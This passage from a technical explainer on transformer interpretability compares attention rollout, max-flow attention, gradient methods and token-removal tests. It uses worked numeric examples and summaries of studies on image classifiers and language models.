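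Softmax saturates in the same way. For a head that divides its attention between two tokens, with weight $a$ on one of them, the pattern term is the product of $a(1-a)$, the difference between their vectors, and the change in score. The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 when the weights are equal but only about 0.01 when one of them is 0.99. The induction head in the example would ideally put nearly all its weight on "Byron", and the gradient would then give the first "Ada" hardly any credit, even though the match depends on it. A weight of 0.99 still counts in a rollout map when the softmax saturates, but this only helps flow attribution credit "Byron", which the head copies, and not the first "Ada".

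Gradients are also noisy. In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) notes that they fluctuate strongly in deep networks and produce speckled maps, and that the gradient-weighted rollout of Chefer and colleagues tends to break up in deep models that combine images and text. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input. In the ViT-B/16 comparison in *Playing the Network Backward*, averaging 50 copies raised localization from 0.411 to 0.517, but also raised the time per image from 0.02 to 1.12 seconds.

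Shen's method, GLIMPSE, instead gives more weight to heads whose attention coincides with positive gradients, as well as to later layers and layers with larger gradients. It requires one backward pass for each word of the model's answer. On a visual question-answering dataset, GLIMPSE's maps matched human attention much better than earlier methods' maps did, but that does not show that they are faithful to the model.

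Rollout avoids gradient noise. In *Playing the Network Backward*, small changes to the image altered rollout maps much less than plain gradient maps, with maximum sensitivities of 0.208 and 1.290 respectively. This stability is useful for comparing maps across many inputs, but it is not evidence of accuracy, because a map that never changed would also be perfectly stable.

The remaining weakness is that gradients are local. They describe the effect of very small changes to a vector, but a user who asks what a word contributed usually wants to know what would happen without it. Integrated gradients cover larger changes, but the result depends on the baseline, and the line from the baseline to the input passes through vectors that correspond to no actual word. Freezing the attention weights doesn't solve this either, because removing a token would change them.

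The example of the head with weights of 0.5 on the numbers 1 and 3 distinguishes all these questions. If removing one token shifts the head's full weight to the other, the output rises from 2 to 3 without the first token and falls from 2 to 1 without the second.

| Method | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input, attention frozen | 0.5 | 1.5 |
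| Gradient × input, full | 0 | 3 |
| Effect of removing the token on the output, with sign reversed | −1 | 1 |

Only removing the first token shows that it lowers the output. Its frozen score is positive, which is arithmetically correct because the head added half of 1 to its output. Its full gradient is zero, which is also correct for a very small change.

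## Do flow scores predict what happens when tokens are removed?

Researchers remove tokens in several ways, and the measured effects of removing the same token can differ in size and even in sign. This complicates what looks like the most direct check on a claim that a token mattered, which is to run the model again without it and see what changes.

### Three ways to remove a token

- Token replacement swaps the token for a placeholder, such as an unknown-word marker, before the model runs. The placeholder then has its own key, value and attention weight. Deleting the token outright also changes the input, and it shifts the positions of all later tokens.
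- Masking attention edges sets the token's scores before softmax to minus infinity, so that no position can attend to it. Softmax then shares out its weight among the other tokens. AT2's training data came from masking of this kind in every layer at once.
- Value zeroing keeps every attention weight and sets the token's value vector to zero. Other positions still attend to the token but receive nothing from it.

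A single head is enough to show the difference. Let each token's value be one number $v_k$ and its attention weight $p_k$, so the head's output is $y = \sum_k p_k v_k$. Masking token $j$ takes $p_j v_j$ out of the sum. The remaining weights add up to $1 - p_j$, and softmax scales them up so that they sum to 1 again. The original output minus the new one is therefore

$$y - \frac{y - p_j v_j}{1 - p_j} = \frac{p_j\,(v_j - y)}{1 - p_j} .$$

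Zeroing the value changes the output by just $p_j v_j$. For three tokens with $y = 0.77$, the two kinds of removal give:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Effect of masking | 0.345 | 0.056 | −0.197 |
| Effect of zeroing the value | 0.6 | 0.27 | −0.1 |

Under masking, the third token has more than three times the effect of the second, even though it has the least attention. The formula also equals $p_j$ times the gap between $v_j$ and the weighted average of the other values. For the second token, that average is 0.71, close to its own value of 0.9, so the other tokens largely make up for its removal. For the third token, the average is 0.97, far from its own value of −1. Under value zeroing, the other tokens don't make up for the removed value, and in this example larger attention weights give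 larger effects.

The effect of replacing a token also depends on the placeholder. If a placeholder with a value of 0 gets the third token's old weight of 0.1, the effect is −0.1, the same as with value zeroing. If it gets a weight of 0.4, the output falls from 0.77 to 0.58 and the effect is +0.19, so the third token seems to have raised the output even though its value is −1.

The choice of removal method matters most for attention sinks. If a sink adds nothing to the attention output, zeroing its value has no effect, but masking it increases the other tokens' contributions. Whether a sink's high rollout score counts as an error therefore depends on the removal method.

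### Redundancy, interactions and unnatural inputs

Even a correct account of what each token contributed to a network's output can disagree with the effects of removing tokens one at a time. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "excellent" or "superb" and 0 otherwise. If a review contains both words, removing either one has no effect, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. A flow map with high scores for both words would look wrong when tested by single removals, even though the model relies on the pair.

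Interactions between tokens can instead inflate the effects. If the output is 1 only when "not" and "bad" both appear, removing either word lowers it to 0, so the two effects add up to 2. Rollout scores always sum to 1, so they cannot match such effects in size. Rank correlations ignore scale, which is one reason to prefer them for this comparison.

Removing a token can also change the output because the resulting input is unlike anything in the training data, such as a sentence with an unknown-word marker in place of its subject or a photograph with a black square in it. The experimenter cannot easily separate this effect from the effect of losing the token's information.

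### The original test

Abnar and Zuidema tested their two methods in 2020 on the singular-or-plural verb task. Their six-layer encoder, with 8 heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers, was 96% accurate. In each of 2,000 test sentences, they replaced every token in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, a procedure they called blank-out. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the scores each method gave the tokens from the CLS position. They repeated the comparison with input gradients in place of blank-out.

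| Scores from CLS | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Max-flow attention | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In this model, rollout and max-flow attention both agreed with blank-out far better than raw attention did at the final layer. They also did better in the middle layers. Raw attention had correlations of about −0.1 with blank-out in layers 3 and 4, while rollout had already reached 0.62 by layer 4 and max-flow attention 0.70 by layer 3.

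But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, almost as high as rollout through all six layers. Against gradients, the two scored 0.53 and 0.54, an equally small gap. In this model, the tokens' vectors had hardly mixed by the first layer, and most of the selection apparently happened there. Rollout added little to the best single layer, but with rollout users don't need to know in advance which layer that is.

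The first-layer figures also show how sensitive the rank correlation is to a single token. At layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the identity matrix, which raises CLS's own score and halves the scores of all the other tokens. Those tokens stay in the same order, so the fall from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from the CLS score alone. With twelve tokens, moving one from the bottom of a perfect ranking to the top lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.54, so a drop of this size is not surprising.

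Agreement also varied widely across sentences. The standard deviation at the final layer was 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for max-flow attention, so agreement was much weaker than average for some sentences. Abnar and Zuidema judged max-flow attention the more reliable method. Its scores agreed with blank-out better than rollout's did in layers 2 to 5, but at the final layer they agreed better only with gradients.

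They also tried replacing a noun in individual sentences with one of the opposite number, a gentler change than removing it. In a sentence that began "the article on" and later included the plural "systems", changing "article" to "articles" reversed the model's decision. Both methods gave high scores to "article" and to the distractor, "systems". A map like this highlights a word the decision depends on but doesn't distinguish it from the distractor.

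The correlations were much weaker in a pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients for 100 examples on DistilBERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews from SST-2. At the final layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for max-flow attention, and no correlation exceeded 0.14 at any layer. With standard deviations of about 0.2, each mean has a standard error of about 0.02, so the differences between methods are barely distinguishable from chance. They did not report blank-out results for this model. The strong correlations in the 2020 paper thus come from one small network on a task where a single noun usually determines the answer.

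### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, argued that replacing a token is a poor way to study how a layer mixes information. A different input vector produces different queries and keys, so the attention weights change, and the experiment no longer describes the original run. Their method keeps the weights. To measure how much position $i$ takes from token $j$ in one layer, they set $j$'s value vector to zero in every head while computing position $i$. They then let the result pass through the rest of the layer and compare it with the original output:

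$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\!\left(\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j},\ \tilde x_i\right) .$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the layer's normal output at position $i$, $\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j}$ is the output without $j$'s value, and the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. Since the calculation runs the whole layer, the score reflects the residual path, both normalizations and the feed-forward block without a rule for splitting them.

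Mohebbi and colleagues tested the scores on BERT and two similar encoders. They took 4,276 examples from BLiMP, a collection of paired sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, and used half for the test and half for fine-tuning. They hid a word whose correct form depends on one other word, the cue. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, they hid "do", whose cue is "pictures". BERT chose the right form 96% of the time before any fine-tuning, so it must have been using the cue. They then checked how much of the vector at the hidden word's position each method attributed to the cue.

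Raw attention did worse than random scores. The length-based scores of Kobayashi and colleagues did much better, but adding the residual path and the first normalization removed most of that gain. Value zeroing gave the cues the most credit in every layer. Mohebbi and colleagues also report that this method was more faithful to the model's decisions than the alternatives.

The cue test is weaker in the later layers, where information from "pictures" may already have spread to neighbouring positions. A low score for the position of "pictures" would then be correct. Value zeroing also shares two of rollout's limits. It measures the change in a vector rather than in a prediction, and it holds attention fixed, so it misses a token whose role is to direct attention elsewhere within the layer.

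### Recent removal tests on images

Most of the newer comparisons of rollout with removal come from image classifiers. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested rollout on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers, using two datasets. One consisted of wafer maps, 64-by-64 grids marking the working and defective chips on a silicon disc. The other, MVTec AD, consisted of photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects.

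Their deletion test sets pixels to zero, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measures the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. They compared rollout with Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activations with their gradients, and with RISE, which is also based on removal. RISE runs the model on 4,000 randomly masked copies of the image and gives a pixel a high score if the model tends to be confident when that pixel is visible.

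| Method on ViT-Tiny | Wafer maps, deletion area (lower is better) | MVTec AD, deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.480 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | – |
| Last layer's attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |

On the wafer maps, rollout was far better than a random order and than Grad-CAM. It also beat the last layer's attention on both datasets, which is fairly direct evidence that multiplying across layers can help. RISE beat rollout on both. (The wafer results for rollout and the last layer average three training runs. In the run on which Jia and colleagues tested RISE, rollout scored 0.221.)

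The ranking of rollout and RISE on the MVTec AD photographs depends on RISE's settings and the direction of the test. The table's result for RISE used masks with an 8-by-8 grid. With finer grids, on 50 images instead of 200, its area rose to 0.989 and 0.914, worse than rollout's. In the reverse test, which starts from an empty image and inserts the highest-scoring pixels first, rollout scored 0.855 and RISE 0.792 (higher is better). Rollout also overlapped more with the actual defects than RISE did.

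Jia and colleagues also varied what replaced the removed pixels. When they blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the deletion area for rollout on wafer maps rose from 0.221 to 0.693. The area for Grad-CAM on ResNet18, a convolutional network, rose from 0.486 to 0.559, which made it the best of the four model-and-method pairs they compared. Either replacement is defensible. Zero is the background value in a wafer map, so it removes a defect cleanly, whereas the classifier may still detect a blurred cluster of defects. But zeros in the middle of a wafer create patterns that were absent from the classifier's training data. Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a property of the combination of model, explanation method and type of removal, and their results support this well.

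Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) obtained worse results for rollout on a larger model, ViT-B/16. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, they compared 13 attribution methods on 1,000 photographs, applying rollout only to that model. Rollout's faithfulness correlation, which compares the scores of small sets of changed pixels with the resulting changes in output, was −0.023. Its faithfulness estimate, a second measure, was −0.120, the lowest of all 13 methods on that model.

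The first of these figures is very weak evidence about rollout. Every method on every model scored between −0.072 and 0.085, and the methods did not differ significantly ($p = 0.57$). Even occlusion, which slides a patch over the image and records the change in output, scored only 0.001 on ViT-B/16. The evaluation changed 224 features at a time in images of 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and made only 20 changes per image. Such small changes may hardly affect the output, in which case the scores mostly measure correlation with noise.

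The faithfulness estimate is somewhat more informative. On ViT-B/16, RISE and occlusion scored highest, at 0.089 and 0.079. But the differences between methods on this measure were also not significant after Nishankar and colleagues corrected for testing five measures ($p = 0.055$). They left rollout out of that test because it applied to only one of the eight models. The result is a reason for caution about using rollout on photographs, but it does not prove that rollout's scores run opposite to true importance.

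Rollout scored slightly better than Grad-CAM in one medical study. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (Asare, Sagoe and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in a model that outlines foot ulcers in photographs. Over 200 images, the combined insertion and deletion score, where values closer to zero are better, was −0.069 for rollout and −0.116 for Grad-CAM ($p = 0.038$). However, the model performed just as well when Asare and colleagues retrained it without its transformer layers, with an overlap score of 0.808 instead of 0.804. It is therefore unclear how much those layers contributed to the original model's output, and so how much an attention map could explain.

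### Language models

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, the most relevant comparison for current language models, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied whether open models can be used to explain closed ones. They gave models a passage and a true-or-false question from BoolQ, removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, and measured the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false". They also computed rollout, with the standard residual share, in five open models: Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The study covered 3,270 prompts and 27,516 sentences. The table gives the median squared correlation between pairs of models, where 1 is perfect agreement. All the pairs are of open models, except that the word-level figure in the last row also covers removal effects in six other models that the study treated as closed.

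| Compared between two models | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout with rollout | 0.861 | 0.816 |
| Effects of removal with effects of removal | 0.399 | – |
| Rollout with effects of removal | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The models' rollout maps closely resembled one another but predicted almost nothing about the effect of removing a sentence. The highest value for any pair of models was 0.063. Simply averaging the attention weights did no better, with a median of 0.005. On three further benchmarks, covering inference, pronouns and reading comprehension, rollout's median never exceeded 0.020.

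Each of these comparisons takes the rollout scores from one model and the removal effects from another. How well rollout predicts removal within a single model could in principle be different, but the other two numbers limit how different. For any three sets of scores $a$, $b$ and $c$, the correlations must satisfy

$$r_{bc} \le r_{ab}\, r_{ac} + \sqrt{(1 - r_{ab}^2)(1 - r_{ac}^2)} .$$

Let $a$ be the first model's rollout, $b$ the second model's rollout and $c$ the second model's removal effects. If the medians held for one pair of models, the squared correlations would be $r_{ab}^2 = 0.861$ and $r_{ac}^2 = 0.003$. The second model's own rollout could then explain at most about 18% of the variation in its removal effects.

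The comparison puts attention at a disadvantage because rollout scores are never negative, while a sentence that supports the answer "false" has a negative effect on the log-odds. If half of the important sentences raised the log-odds and half lowered them, even a perfect unsigned measure of importance would have a correlation of zero. Chlenski and colleagues avoided this problem for another unsigned quantity, the size of the change in the model's final vector, by comparing it with the size of the removal effect, ignoring the sign. It explained 10.8% of the variation over all sentences and 42.5% when they removed only sentences from the passage. The same comparison would be a fairer test of rollout.

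The rollout maps are nearly identical, probably because standard rollout in a deep causal model moves nearly all the credit to the start of the text. All five models have a causal mask and every BoolQ prompt opens with the same instructions, so the maps would agree whatever the passage said. This would also explain why the rollout scores had almost no correlation (at most 0.054) with the same models' average attention weights. The failure may be due more to the fixed residual share than to flow attribution itself, since measured shares brought rollout much closer to the average effect of blanking out each position. But an average profile by position does not identify the sentence that decided a particular answer, and nobody has yet shown that rollout with measured shares can identify it.

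### Are max-flow scores Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved in 2021 that max-flow attention yields Shapley values. Shapley values are usually used to handle redundancy and interactions, because they average over removals of many groups of tokens. In the "excellent" and "superb" example, each word would get 0.5 instead of 0. So the proof might seem to connect flow scores with the effects of removing tokens.

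A Shapley value is defined for a game, which assigns a payoff $v(S)$ to every group $S$ of players. Let the players join the group one at a time. A player's Shapley value is the amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders. In the game for max-flow attention, the players are the tokens of one layer, and the payoff is the amount of flow that passes through the group:

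$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the flow through token $i$. No edges connect tokens in the same layer, so no flow counts twice. Whenever token $i$ joins, the payoff rises by exactly $f_i$, whatever the order. Its average contribution is therefore $f_i$, which completes the proof.

The proof works because a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores, so the same argument applies to any list of numbers. In the three-token example, the rollout scores (0.1975, 0.3525, 0.45) are the Shapley values of a game in which each group's payoff is the sum of its tokens' rollout scores. Being a Shapley value is therefore a reason to rely on a score only if the game itself is worth explaining.

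The argument also needs all the $f_i$ to come from one joint flow. Max-flow attention instead calculates a separate maximum for each token, which gave (0.40, 0.50, 0.60) in the example. A more natural game would pay each group the maximum flow that the network can send to its members together. The payoffs are then:

| Group | Maximum joint flow |
|---|---|
| First token | 0.40 |
| Second token | 0.50 |
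| Third token | 0.60 |
| First and second | 0.65 |
| First and third | 0.90 |
| Second and third | 0.95 |
| All three | 1.00 |

If the first token joins first, it adds 0.40. It adds 0.15 after the second token alone, 0.30 after the third alone and 0.05 after both. Over the six orders, its average is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 2 \times 0.05}{6} = 0.225 .$$

The other two tokens get 0.30 and 0.475. All the tokens' scores sum to 1, and they differ from both the separate maxima and the rollout scores. Using a single joint flow instead does not give unique scores, as Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found, because different maximum flows give the tokens different shares.

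In every version of the game, the payoff that the players divide is flow. Explaining a prediction would require a different payoff, the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The two games can give very different answers. In the earlier case where rollout described the network exactly, the three tokens added 0.79, −0.3525 and 0 to a classifier's output. These contributions are the Shapley values for the prediction when attention is frozen and absent tokens are set to zero. Max-flow attention gives its highest score, 0.60, to the third token, even though that token added nothing to the output.

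The prediction game takes a lot of computation because 20 tokens form more than a million groups, so researchers usually estimate its values from a sample. They must also decide how to remove the absent tokens, and that choice affects the results, as it does in a deletion test.

### Do deletion tests favour ablation methods?

A method that scores tokens by removing them has an advantage in a test that removes tokens. In the wafer experiment, RISE computed its scores by setting masked pixels to zero, and the deletion test removed pixels the same way. AT2 had a similar advantage over the gradient baseline. A stricter comparison would build the scores with one kind of removal and test them with another. Jia and colleagues applied the blur test only to rollout and Grad-CAM, so it is unknown how much of RISE's lead would remain under that test.

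Ablation methods do not always have the advantage, however. On MVTec AD, RISE lost the deletion test to Grad-CAM on three of the four models, with the widest gap on ResNet18 (0.886 to 0.413). In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, a plain gradient map had the best faithfulness estimate on Swin-B, a transformer with local attention windows, scoring 0.159 to occlusion's −0.045. Redundant words can also put ablation at a disadvantage. Blank-out gives "excellent" and "superb" zero each, so a deletion test guided by its scores would remove them last. A flow map that ranked both words first would pass the same test easily.

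Deletion tests measure whether a prediction depends on the tokens that a map highlights, which matters to users. Their results are most useful when they compare methods on the same model and include a random order. On the wafer maps, Grad-CAM scored 0.486 on ResNet18, close to the 0.498 for a random order, so Rollout's large lead over Grad-CAM was partly due to Grad-CAM's poor performance. Rollout's lead over a random order on its own model is good evidence that it found relevant pixels.

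Agreement between two attribution methods is weaker evidence than success in such a test, because they may share a bias. Rollout maps from different language models agreed closely but predicted almost nothing. When the output is saturated, two gradient methods can likewise both show that a token had no influence. Agreement is more informative when the methods have little in common. Blank-out uses only the model's outputs and rollout uses only its attention weights, so their correlation of 0.71 on the verb task is hard to explain unless both reflect something about the model or the sentences.

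The correlation could still come from something simple about the sentences. Subjects tend to appear in certain places, so a score based only on a token's position might also correlate with blank-out. Abnar and Zuidema's tables include no such baseline, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.71 depends on the attention weights.
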